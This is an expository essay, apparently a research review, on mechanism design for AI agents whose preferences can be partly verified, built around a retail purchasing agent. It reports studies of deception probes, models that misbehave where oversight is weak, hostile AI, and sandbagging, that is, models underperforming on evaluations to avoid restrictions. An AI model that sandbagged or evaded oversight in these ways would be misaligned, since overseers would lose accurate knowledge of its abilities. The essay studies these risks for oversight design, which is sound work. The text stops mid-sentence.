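# Designing rules for AI agents whose preferences can be partly verified

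## What a principal does not know about an AI agent

Mechanism design is the part of economics concerned with writing rules for people who know things the rule-writer does not. An auctioneer does not know what each bidder would pay, and a regulator does not know a utility's true costs. Asking them is unreliable, since both the bidders and the utility have reason to misstate their answers. Mechanism designers therefore start from the outcome somebody wants and work back to rules under which self-interested people would produce it. Most of the field assumes that the rule-writer cannot check what people claim, but a smaller literature examines what changes when some claims can be checked. AI systems are a new subject for that literature. Their developers can read the numbers inside them, but even the company that built a system does not clearly know what it "wants".

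### A firm that lets an agent place its orders

Suppose a chain of hardware shops hands its weekly purchasing to an AI system. The chain is the *principal*, the party that delegates the task and sets the rules. The AI system is the *agent*, which reads sales records and suppliers' messages and decides how many units to order. The chain wants orders to match demand, because leftover stock and empty shelves both cost money. But a reward used in training may have penalized empty shelves more than leftover stock, so that the agent now tends to order too much. The chain cannot tell whether its agent has this tendency or is neutral. An agent's *type* is everything private about it that matters for the rules, and here there are two types, neutral and overstocking.

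The chain might ask the agent which type it is. The agent's answer is a *report*. A *mechanism*, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz used the word in 1960, is a rule fixed in advance that assigns an outcome to every possible message. Suppose the rule lets an agent order any quantity if it reports being neutral, but limits it to 600 units a week if it reports being an overstocker. An overstocking agent then does better by reporting that it is neutral, so the chain learns nothing from the report. This mechanism is not *incentive compatible*, which would require that no type gain by misreporting.

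Suppose that, instead of asking the agent its type, the chain offers it a choice between a steady limit of 600 units every week and an uneven limit of 900 units in one week of the month and 500 in the others. Suppose also that the neutral agent picks the steady limit and the overstocker picks the uneven one. The chain could get the same result by asking the agent its type and announcing that it will give the steady limit to an agent that says it is neutral and the uneven limit to one that says it is an overstocker. Neither type can gain by lying, because a lie would only get it the terms it already turned down.

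That is a small version of the proof of the *revelation principle*, which says that whatever any mechanism can achieve, a mechanism in which agents report their types truthfully can achieve too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written to explain that year's economics prize, gives the general version. If type $t$ sends message $m(t)$ in the original mechanism, the new one asks for the type and treats the answer $t'$ as if the agent had sent $m(t')$. The chain therefore needs to search only among truthful questionnaires, and if none of them gets it what it wants, no interview or bidding game will either. It may still have to concede something to get truthful answers, as it did with the 900-unit week. The Academy also notes that the principle leaves open whether the same rules have a worse equilibrium that the participants might settle into.

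### Four things inside one type

"Neutral" and "overstocking" describe only what the agent prefers. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) defines an AI agent's type as four objects, $t = (A, u, h, \pi)$. The set $A$ contains the actions the agent can carry out, such as operating a certain supplier's website or splitting one large order into several small ones. Its preference $u$ assigns a number to each combination of an order and a level of demand. Its belief $h$ is what it expects demand to be before it looks at this week's data, and its information $\pi$ is how closely the data it then reads will track real demand.

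Suppose demand is 500 and the agent orders 700. It may prefer full shelves, have started with the belief that demand is near 700 at this time of year, have misread a supplier's message, or be able to order only in pallets of 350. The invoice is the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A limit on orders restrains an agent that prefers full shelves, but one that misread a message needs better data, and a limit may only prevent it from ordering enough in a week when demand really is high.

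Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, distinguishes execution capability, which is what an agent can do, from authorization, which is what the mechanism lets it do. If the chain's purchasing software rejects any order above 600 units, that limit changes the agent's authorization but not its type. Tian also lets the type change over time, whereas Bergemann and colleagues hold it fixed.

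An AI agent differs from a bidder in one more way that matters for the rules. The bidder's part ends with the bid, whereas the agent reports, then receives its private data, and then acts. It could declare itself neutral and go on to order 5,000 units. A mechanism for such an agent has to secure obedience as well as honesty, and it has to do so jointly, because the tempting deviation may combine a lie with a disobedient act. In simplified form, the condition that Bergemann and colleagues impose is

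$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[u_t(a_t(s),\theta) + r(t,a_t(s))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[u_t(d(s),\theta) + r(\hat t,d(s))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is actual demand, $s$ is the data the agent sees, $a_t(s)$ is the order the mechanism recommends to type $t$ given that data, and $r$ is the reward attached to a report and an order. The left side is what type $t$ expects if it reports truthfully and follows the recommendation. The right side is what it expects if it claims to be $\hat t$ and then orders by some plan $d$ of its own. The inequality must hold for every type $t$ can pass itself off as and every plan $t$ can execute. A prohibition is the special case in which the reward is minus infinity.

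Bergemann and colleagues use "report" to mean any behaviour before deployment that the principal's rules depend on, including test scores and a record from a probationary period. An agent can misreport without scheming. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the others, the models they keep will tend to be ones that misbehave only where oversight is weak, whether or not any of them understands the situation.

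### Why the developer does not know either

A developer may know little about the preferences of an agent it made, much as an employer knows little about the motives of a stranger it hires. Nobody writes preferences into a language model. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text and then, in post-training, rewards some outputs over others. The network ends up with a pattern that scores well, but many different patterns may score equally well on the training cases and lead to different behavior on cases that the training never covered.

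OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the company launched its model GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in samples where the personality was switched off. The first clear sign came in November, and the company retired the personality in March. By the time it found the cause, a later model was already in training and had picked up the habit too.

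A verbal tic is very different from a preference about outcomes, but the case is informative because everything favoured the developer, which owned the reward and the training data, and anyone could count the symptom with a word search. A tendency to overstock only when demand is uncertain would be much harder to notice, and even harder to trace.

A developer cannot infer a model's preferences directly from how it was trained, so for more serious matters it has to argue from indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, preferences at odds with what the company intended) that the company is unaware of. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on the particular training that these models received, and on an assessment of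 the finished models. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

The hardware chain knows far less. It rents the agent and sees what the agent writes and orders, but it cannot see the rewards or the training data. Nor can it inspect the model's internals unless the developer has published the weights. Specialists know only somewhat more. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions. The reviewers' organisation, the evaluation group METR, had closer access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a question unrelated to preferences. Even then, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration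 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

### In what sense the agent wants anything

Bergemann and colleagues allow two readings of the claim that software prefers 700 units to 500. On the literal reading, an AI system's preferences are whatever its training has reinforced. On the as-if reading, which economists know from the theory of revealed preference, "preference" is shorthand for stable choices. If the system's choices are consistent enough, one can describe them as though it were maximising some function $u$, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it.

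The as-if reading, which treats a preference as a summary of an agent's choices, is enough for writing rules. It is less helpful for finding the preference in the network, because the summary need not correspond to any single thing there. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have beliefs and desires by asking about their internal representations and their dispositions to act. A mechanism designer can work with the dispositions alone, but interpretability researchers also need the representations.

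The evidence on whether the choices are stable enough is mixed. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the one chosen. Models favoured the shorter version of a job more strongly when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. More capable models were less prone to cycles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and which no function $u$ can represent. Many of the preferences, including the aversion to tedium, had no evident source in the training objectives. But *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) examined 48 combinations of model and trade-off, some involving deletion or restricted capabilities, and found meaningful coherence in only 5 and no detectable structure in 26. Its models were older and its choices stranger, which may explain part of the difference. A firm would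 still be unwise to infer that an agent with a stable preference about one kind of task, such as sorting lists, also has a stable preference about stock levels.

A model may also not work harder for outcomes it consistently chooses. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to each of seven models and predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome to work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work produced after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. A principal should therefore not count on getting more effort by promising outcomes that rank high in a model's choices. This does not apply to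 rewards during training, which alter the weights directly, or to a hard limit in the purchasing software, which does not depend on the agent's motives.

A model's measured preferences also depend on the prompt. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same pairs of options while varying the surrounding task, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Across 1.2 million choices, the ordering of outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found something similar in games about dividing money, where most models favoured equal splits until the researchers hid the social context or adjusted the models' internal activity. Bergemann and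 colleagues accept the point and treat their results as conditional on the prompt. For the hardware chain, the relevant type is therefore the agent's type under its purchasing instructions, which is different from the same model's type in open-ended chat.

### Looking inside, and other ways to check

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how each part of the network affects the next. As the model processes a text, it computes further numbers, its *activations*, which change from word to word. *Interpretability* means trying to infer from weights and activations what the model represents or computes. One of its simplest tools is the *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations to tell apart texts that researchers have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the text when the sum passes a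 threshold. Researchers can score a probe only if they already know the right answer, and nobody knows it for an ordinary model's preferences. They therefore build *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or hidden goal, and check whether the probe detects it.

A probe detects what its training examples had in common, which may be narrower than its name suggests. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured deception probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A single all-purpose probe improved on the baseline AUC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception, with hindsight, improved on it by 0.108. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes mixed results from direct comparisons between probes and monitors that read only a model's text. Even a perfect deception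 probe would not fully address the hardware chain's concern, because it would pass an agent that overstocks openly.

Probes are one of several ways to check an agent's type. The agent can present evidence itself, for example by completing a difficult order, which proves that it can. The principal can run tests, such as a simulated month of purchasing with invented demand. It can also pay for an inspection, which is expensive enough that the principal must choose when to order one. Or a third party, typically the developer or an auditor, can present evidence about the agent. Which of these a reading of the agent's internals counts as depends on who holds the weights. For the developer, a probe is a cheap test and a long study of the network is an inspection. The hardware chain does not hold the weights, so it receives both as third-party evidence.

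Checks on behaviour reveal an agent's abilities more reliably than its preferences. Completing a task shows that the agent is able to do it, though failing may only mean that it is hiding its ability. Purchases cannot establish what the agent prefers, because one that prefers to overstock can order exactly 500 units when demand is 500, and keep doing so for as long as good conduct earns it a higher limit. Examining the agent's internals might help, since the two types could differ there in a way the overstocker cannot hide, even when their invoices are identical. The principal would still need to decide what such an examination must show before basing rules on it.

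## Working out what reports alone can achieve

Before paying to check an agent, a principal should know how well it can do without checking. Bergemann and colleagues work this out in a model that uses one number for the situation and another for the agent's preference. For the hardware chain, the situation is this week's demand $\theta$, measured in thousands of units and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees $\theta$ exactly and orders a quantity $a$. The chain loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent acts as if its own loss were $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so it wants to order $a=\theta+b$. The number $b$ is its *bias*, which is zero for a neutral agent and positive for one that overstocks. The agent knows $b$, while the chain knows only how likely each value is. The chain pays no rewards and can only decide which quantities the agent may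 order.

Suppose that $b$ is either 0 or 0.4, with equal odds, so that an overstocker wants 400 units more than the shops will sell. Suppose also that an error of 100 units costs the chain $1,000, so that a loss of 0.01 in the model is $1,000 a week.

### One cap for an agent of unknown bias

If the chain sets no limit, it loses nothing with a neutral agent and $0.4^2=0.16$ with an overstocker, for an average loss of 0.080. This is only slightly better than ordering a fixed 500 units every week without the agent, which loses 1/12, or about 0.083. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study whether to delegate in a more general setting in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that a principal should delegate every possible decision only to an agent whose values nearly match its own. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense despite considerable misalignment,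 if the agent's knowledge advantage is large enough. In the chain's case, the agent's knowledge of demand barely outweighs its possible bias.

Limiting orders helps considerably. Under a *cap* $\bar a$, the highest order the chain permits, the agent orders $\theta+b$ or $\bar a$, whichever is lower. Suppose first that the chain knows the agent's bias. Raising the cap slightly changes the order only in weeks when demand is above $\bar a-b$. At the bottom of that range the capped order is too high by $b$, and at the top, where demand is 1, it is too low by $1-\bar a$. The average loss changes at the rate $b^2-(1-\bar a)^2$, so the best cap makes the two errors equal, at $\bar a=1-b$. If the bias is 0.5 or more, the best cap is 0.5 and the agent's knowledge is of no use. The best cap is 600 units for the overstocker and 1,000 for the neutral agent, whose orders it doesn't restrict.

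A chain that does not know the bias has to balance the same errors on average. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the possible biases, the best single cap is

$$\bar a^*=1-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]},$$

provided that no possible bias is larger than the cap. Here $\mathbb{E}[b^2]=0.08$ and the cap is 0.717, or 717 units.

| Rule | Loss, neutral agent | Loss, overstocker | Average loss | Weekly cost |
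|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of 500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | $8,330 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.0800 | $8,000 |
| One cap of 717 | 0.0075 | 0.0796 | 0.0436 | $4,360 |
| Bias known, caps of 1,000 and 600 | 0 | 0.0747 | 0.0373 | $3,730 |

### Why a choice of limits does no better

The chain would like to give the neutral agent a cap of 1,000 units and the overstocker a cap of 600. It cannot do this just by asking agents for their type, because in this model every type can freely make any report, which economists call *cheap talk*. But the chain could attach a drawback to the higher cap that an overstocker would give something up to avoid.

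Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows what such a menu has to look like. Different caps alone will not separate the types, since the more biased agent always takes the higher one. The chain therefore has to leave a gap in the neutral agent's permitted orders by forbidding some band of middling quantities. It can then get each type to pick the terms meant for it by offering the overstocker a slightly lower cap with no gap but a minimum order of 400 units. The minimum doesn't restrict the overstocker, which never wants to order less than 400, but it keeps the neutral agent from choosing those terms.

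The menu works, but the gap does the chain more harm than good. Each unit by which the overstocker's cap is lowered slightly from the common cap of 717 reduces the chain's loss from that type by 0.08 on the model's scale. It also makes the overstocker worse off by 0.466, by its own measure, so the gap has to make the other terms worse by 0.466 too to keep it from switching. A gap between 400 and 717 units hurts both types equally, and the chain shares the neutral agent's preferences exactly, so the chain loses 0.466 on the neutral agent to gain 0.08 on the overstocker, a ratio of nearly six to one.

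That calculation covers only small changes from one starting point, but Bergemann and colleagues prove that no menu of fixed permission sets beats the common cap. They take any menu that the types would answer honestly and replace each type's set with a plain cap that the type finds equally good, which never raises the chain's loss. The replacement caps cannot fall as bias rises, because a more biased type would then have preferred to pose as a less biased one. The chain's preferred caps do fall as bias rises, so some single cap is better for the chain whatever the agent's type. For instance, if the replacement caps were 650 for the neutral agent and 700 for the overstocker, a common cap of 680 would be closer to the chain's preferred cap for each, which is 1,000 for the neutral agent and 600 for the overstocker.

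Tanner had already reached this conclusion for any finite number of biases with any odds, and had also found when it fails. A gap in the permitted orders makes the agent's errors more variable, since the agent rounds down in some weeks and up in others. A principal whose loss grows with the square of the error, or faster, will therefore prefer one cap. If the loss is proportional to the error, a gap may not hurt the principal. In Tanner's example, the possible biases are 0.1 and 0.4, and the best single rule permits orders from 100 to 700 units. The principal does better by forbidding the less biased agent orders between 400 and 600, while letting the more biased one order between 400 and 690. A real shop's losses may be close to proportional, with each leftover unit costing about as much as the one before it. But using two rules lowers the average loss in the example by only about 0.3%,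 so a chain with proportional costs would lose little by using one cap.

### What a perfect check would be worth

Suppose a test could reveal the agent's bias without error. The chain would set the cap at $1-b$ for each agent and lose $b^2-\tfrac43 b^3$, as long as the bias is at most 0.5. Under the single cap, the average loss that Bergemann and colleagues derive is

$$L^*=\mathbb{E}[b^2]-\tfrac23\big(\mathbb{E}[b^2]\big)^{3/2}-\tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[b^3].$$

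Subtracting the average loss with known bias gives the value of perfect verification:

$$V=\tfrac23\Big(\mathbb{E}[b^3]-\big(\mathbb{E}[b^2]\big)^{3/2}\Big).$$

The paper does not state this formula, which is derived from its two loss formulas. $V$ is zero when the chain already knows the bias and positive otherwise. In the running case it is about 0.0062, or roughly $620 a week, which is the most the chain should pay for any test of its agent's bias. A noisy test would be worth less, by an amount that depends on its error rates.

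The cap alone saves about $3,640 a week compared with full discretion, and it needs no information about the particular agent. Perfect verification would add about a sixth of that amount. About 60% of the extra value comes from cases where the agent is neutral and the chain can lift the cap, so verification helps more by freeing neutral agents than by restraining biased ones. Most of the loss remains even when the chain knows the bias, because the bias affects every order and a cap is a crude remedy. A reward that offset the bias directly could do much better.

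The value of verification also depends heavily on what the chain already believes. If the bias is $B$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, the formula becomes $V=\tfrac23B^3(p-p^{3/2})$. Doubling the possible bias multiplies the value by eight. For a bias of 0.4, the value is highest when $p$ is 4/9, and at $p=0.01$ it is under $40 a week. A chain that is already nearly sure of its agent's preferences should therefore spend little on verifying them. This does not apply to a developer worried about a rare but catastrophic preference, because the worst outcome in this model is ordering 400 units too many.

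These figures also assume that the chain knows the odds of each level of demand. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and look for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst week. Among fixed rules, no cap then improves on full discretion for a bias of up to 0.5, because any fixed rule that responds to demand exposes the principal to the whole bias at some level of demand. A partly random rule does better. For a bias of 0.4, it always permits a default order of 355 units, always forbids orders above that up to at least 445, and sometimes permits a range of larger orders, with the ends of the range drawn at random by the principal. Its worst-case loss is 0.126, against 0.16 under full discretion.

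He and colleagues show that if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias, the best rule is the one designed for that bound, regardless of the probability that the agent is neutral. Proving a smaller upper bound would help the principal. By their formula, showing that the bias is at most 0.2 instead of 0.4 would cut the guaranteed loss from 0.126 to 0.039.

### Two meanings of interpretability

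Bergemann and colleagues use the same model to ask what kind of training a developer should prefer. They suppose that a training process produces agents with an average bias $\bar b$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ around it, and they call low variance "interpretability". Since $\mathbb{E}[b^2]=\bar b^2+\sigma^2$, the best cap is

$$\bar a^*=1-\sqrt{\bar b^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The squared average bias and the variance enter this formula in the same way, so a developer can get a looser cap for its agent by reducing either one. In that sense, alignment and interpretability are substitutes in control.

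Lowering the average bias and lowering the variance of the bias are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. For biases spread symmetrically around their average, a small rise in variance changes the principal's loss at the rate $\bar a^*-2\bar b$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this rate is 0.66 when the average bias is 0.1 and only 0.08 when it is 0.3, so reducing the variance is about eight times as valuable for the better-aligned agent. The principal gives that agent more freedom, so errors about its bias matter more. Under full discretion, the average and the variance do not interact, because the loss is $\bar b^2+\sigma^2$.

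The rate $\bar a^*-2\bar b$ can also be negative, in which case more variance lowers the loss. For example, a process that always produces a bias of 0.35 gives a loss of 0.0653 under its best cap. One that produces 0.15 or 0.55 with equal odds has the same average bias but gives a loss of 0.0622 under its best cap. The loss is lower because a cap limits the damage from a very biased agent, while a mildly biased one makes good use of its freedom. Once the bias exceeds half the cap, the loss grows more and more slowly as the bias increases, so the harm from a worse agent is smaller than the benefit from a better one.

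This affects which training process a developer should choose. Bergemann and colleagues consider hypothetical processes in which a lower average bias comes with more variance. A developer that gives its agents full discretion would choose a process with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. One that uses the best cap would accept a standard deviation of about 0.20 to lower the average bias to 0.28.

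These comparisons do not show that looking inside a model can leave the principal worse off. The variance in them is a property of the training process, so reducing it means producing different agents. A probe or an audit shows the principal which agent it has without changing that agent. In the example with biases of 0.15 and 0.55, a perfect test would lower the loss from 0.0622 to 0.0507.

More generally, a free signal about the agent at hand never hurts a principal that can commit to its response in advance. The principal can always set the same cap whatever the signal shows, and it will vary the cap only where that helps. The argument assumes that the test does not change the agent's bias or knowledge. It would fail if, for example, the developer trained the model against the probe and so altered the preferences that the probe was meant to detect.

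### An agent that may want the opposite

An overstocker in this model still orders more when demand is higher, so its orders remain useful even though they are too large. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a harsher case, in which an AI either shares the principal's aims completely or wants to do as much harm as possible. Their principal decides which patients to treat. It gains 1 for each treated patient who needs the treatment, loses 1 for each who doesn't, and gets 0 for each untreated patient. It cannot check which kind of AI it has, but it knows what share of patients needs treatment and can reject any report that contradicts this. Its only other choice is which facts about the patients to show the AI.

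The paper's advice is to reveal facts that single out a small group and leave all other patients in one pool. Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the principal will accept at most 10% being treated wrongly. The principal should then reveal an attribute that only 10% of patients have. A hostile AI can get those patients treated needlessly, but not the other 90%. To justify treating the others, it would have to claim that at least half of them need it, and the principal knows that only 30% of all patients do. Much like the chain's cap, the group's size limits the harm without requiring the principal to find out what the AI wants.

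When closer to half of the patients need treatment, a hostile AI has more room to lie. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the principal reveals an attribute that 40% have. At best, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment. But a hostile AI can then report that none of them need it and that two thirds of the others do. The total is still 40%, so the principal accepts the report and treats the 60% who do not need it. The principal can rule out this lie by revealing an attribute that slightly fewer than 20% of patients have, which limits both the possible gain and the possible harm to about 0.2 per patient.

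The best course depends on how much weight the principal puts on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest reading this weight as the probability that the AI is hostile. If 40% need treatment, their formulas imply that the principal should show the AI the more revealing attribute when the weight is below a third, and the rarer one when it is between a third and a half. Above a half, the principal should show the AI nothing and treat nobody.

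## Specifying which types can prove what

A cap of 717 units was the best the hardware chain could do when every agent could claim any bias. It may do better if some agents cannot make certain claims. A driver who gets to the depot at nine, for example, can sign in at ten but not at eight. To use such limits, a principal first has to specify which types each type can pass for.

### The set of claims open to each type

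Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, assign each type $\theta$ a set $M(\theta)$ of the types it can claim to be. This set always contains $\theta$, since an agent can tell the truth. The full list of these sets is the *evidence structure*. If every $M(\theta)$ contains all the types, claims are cheap talk and the results of the previous section apply. If every $M(\theta)$ contains only $\theta$, nobody can lie. Partial verification covers everything in between.

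A principal only needs to rule out lies that an agent would gain from telling. Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019), in *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, call the other lies harmless. A neutral agent that posed as an overstocker would get a cap of 600 units instead of its ideal 1,000, so the chain can ignore that lie. It only has to stop an overstocker from claiming to be neutral. More generally, a principal can start from the rule it would like to use, list the lies that would benefit an agent under that rule, and look for tests that block them.

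### A rule that works only if one type lies

Green and Laffont used an example with three types to show an awkward consequence of partial verification. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) reproduces the example with abstract labels, but the example also fits the hardware chain. Suppose the chain uses exams to grade purchasing agents as basic, competent or expert, and that basic and competent agents can narrowly pass the exam one grade above their own. The chain wants to give competent and expert agents a limit of 900 units and basic agents a limit of 600. The numbers below show how much each limit is worth to each agent.

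| Agent's true grade | Grades it can claim, $M(\theta)$ | Value of 600 limit | Value of 900 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | basic, competent | 10 | 15 |
| Competent | competent, expert | 5 | 10 |
| Expert | expert | 10 | 15 |

Suppose the chain first tries a truthful rule, under which each agent claims its own grade and gets the limit meant for that grade. Claims of "competent" and "expert" must then both get a limit of 900 units. But a basic agent can also claim to be competent, and it will, because that gets it 15 instead of 10. The chain has no other truthful rule to try, because its aim already fixes the limit for each honest claim.

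Now suppose the chain gives 900 units only to agents that claim to be expert. A basic agent can't make that claim and gets 600 whatever it does. A competent agent can, and by claiming to be expert it gets 10 instead of 5. An expert tells the truth. Every agent ends up with the limit the chain intended, but only because the competent agent misreported its grade. An examiner who knows that candidates can gain a grade by cramming does much the same by setting the pass mark a grade higher.

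The revelation principle fails here because its proof relies on the principal sending each agent's message for it. The competent agent would honestly report "competent", and the principal would turn that report into a claim to be expert. But basic agents can also report "competent", so they would benefit from a claim they could never have made themselves.

Green and Laffont identified exactly when this problem cannot arise. Their *nested range condition* is

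$$\theta' \in M(\theta) \;\Rightarrow\; M(\theta') \subseteq M(\theta).$$

Under this condition, an agent that can pass for a given type can also pass for every type that type can pass for. The depot drivers satisfy it, since a driver who arrives at nine can sign in at ten or eleven. The graded agents do not, because a basic agent can pass for a competent one and a competent agent for an expert, but a basic agent cannot pass for an expert. The condition tends to fail where agents can exaggerate only slightly, since two small exaggerations can add up to one larger than an agent can make. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the condition may be too restrictive for this reason among others, and study rules that do not depend on truthful reports.

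### From documents to claims

In Green and Laffont's model, a claim is itself the evidence. *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) starts instead from things that an agent can show. In its example, only an archaeologist who has found a rare coin can show it, but he can also hide it. Nobody can search every hiding place, so showing no coin doesn't prove that he found none. In Green and Laffont's notation, an archaeologist who found the coin can claim either type, while one who didn't can claim only to have found nothing.

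Bull and Watson then ask when a collection of objects and documents reduces to a list of claims like this. Write $E(\theta)$ for the evidence that type $\theta$ can present. Their condition, *evidentiary normality*, requires each type to have a fullest proof $e_\theta$ such that any type able to present $e_\theta$ can also present everything else in $E(\theta)$. An agent can then claim to be $\theta$ exactly when it has all of $\theta$'s evidence, and the resulting sets of possible claims satisfy the nested range condition. Normality holds whenever agents can hand over any combination of their documents, because the fullest proof is then all of the documents together. Bull and Watson think this is common in practice.

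It can fail when an agent has to choose what to show. Suppose one purchasing agent can deal only with domestic suppliers, another only with importers, and a third, the all-rounder, with both, but the chain has time to watch just one trial order. The all-rounder has to demonstrate a domestic order if the chain wants to favour everyone who can deal with domestic suppliers, but an import if it wants to favour everyone who can deal with importers. So neither demonstration can serve as the all-rounder's proof of identity under every rule.

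If the chain wants to favour only the all-rounder, it cannot use a fixed trial, because one of the specialists can pass it. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) shows that choosing the trial at random can solve this. The chain waits until an agent claims both skills and then tosses a coin to decide which one to test. A specialist fails half the time, so it will not make the claim if the loss from failing is at least as large as the gain from passing.

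### Prescribing the evidence as well as the outcome

Strausz argues that the revelation principle fails in the example of the graded agents only because the rule specifies too little. His repair is to have the mechanism prescribe both an outcome and the evidence that the agent must show to get it. The chain first asks each agent its grade, which the agent can answer however it likes, and then applies these terms:

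| Stated grade | Limit | Exam the agent must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 600 | basic |
| Competent | 900 | expert |
| Expert | 900 | expert |

A competent agent can now state its grade honestly and then pass the expert exam. A basic agent that called itself competent would face the same exam and fail. Strausz represents this inability to pass as a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain. With this penalty, the usual incentive constraints apply and truthful mechanisms suffice again. The agents sit the same exams and receive the same limits as under the rule that relied on a lie, but the designer can again check whether an outcome is achievable by checking whether honest answers are optimal.

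The repair assumes that the principal can insist on particular evidence and refuse to act on anything else. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz give an example where this control matters. Each of two types can prove who it is or stay silent, and the principal wants to give each type the outcome it likes less. If the principal must respond to silence with one of the two outcomes, the type that prefers that outcome will stay silent. If the principal can insist on proof, neither type can avoid the outcome it likes less.

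If some outcome is bad for every type, a principal without such control can get the same result by imposing that outcome on any agent that stays silent. The chain has such an outcome, because for an agent with a bias of zero or more, a rule that permits only orders of zero is at least as bad as any other. Evidence games always have one, because every type wants the same thing. For AI agents in general, refusing to deploy the agent may work, but it would not deter an agent that preferred to stay idle.

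Control also makes no difference when every piece of evidence is the fullest proof that some type can give. If a third type in the example had nothing to show, the principal could treat silence as a claim to be that type. Other types could already imitate that type, so this gives them no new way to gain.

### What is lost in computation

Strausz's repair restores the principle, but finding the best rule can still be very hard. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, study a principal that knows who can pass for whom and wants the rule with the lowest expected loss. They prove that when truthful mechanisms do not suffice, the problem is NP-hard, even when there are only two outcomes and every type wants the same one. Unless P = NP, then, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the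 number of types.

With three grades and two limits, the chain could try all eight rules, but with 40 types there would be about a trillion. For each rule, the chain would have to work out which claim every type would make. Prescribing the evidence does not avoid the search, because the chain then has to choose what each type must show, and the number of combinations grows similarly.

The problem is far easier when truthful mechanisms suffice and all types rank the outcomes alike. Zhang and colleagues turn it into a network with weighted links. Each way of cutting the network in two with finite total weight corresponds to one truthful rule, and that weight equals the principal's cost under the rule. Links of infinite weight exclude any rule under which a type could get a better outcome by posing as another. Standard algorithms can then quickly find the cut with the lowest weight, which gives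 the best truthful rule. If types rank the outcomes differently, finding the best deterministic truthful rule is NP-hard again, even with three outcomes, although linear programming can still find the best randomised one.

A principal could run the fast algorithm anyway and accept the best truthful rule it finds, but that rule may be a poor one. Four of the eight rules for the graded agents are truthful, and none of them gives a competent or expert agent a higher limit than a basic one. If the chain insisted on honest claims, it would lose the whole benefit of its exams. It should search all the rules if there are only a few types, and if there are many, it has good reason to look for tests that satisfy the nested range condition.

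### Ability can be hidden but not faked

An AI agent can fail a test of its abilities on purpose but cannot pass without the ability. Bergemann and colleagues build their framework on this asymmetry. They assume that if type A can substantiate everything type B can, and B can substantiate everything type C can, then A can substantiate everything C can. Ability tests come close to satisfying this assumption because of the asymmetry. The assumption gives Bergemann and colleagues a revelation principle for agents that first report and then act. Tian proves a version of the principle for settings in which the claims available to an agent change over time.

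The assumption is an idealisation. A model that had seen the exam's answers during training could pass without the ability, so evaluators have to keep their questions secret or write new ones. The more serious concern is that a model might hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AI companies' safety policies tie deployment conditions to evaluated capability, which could give a model a reason to score low. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of what they had learned.

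Their first worked example asks what an evaluation is worth when agents can sandbag. It uses the ordering model from the previous section, but the agent now also has a capability $c$, the largest order it is able to place. It can pass for any capability up to $c$ and none above, so the nested range condition holds. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the principal knows how bias depends on capability, which they write as $b(c)$. If the chain could see $c$ directly, it would set the cap at

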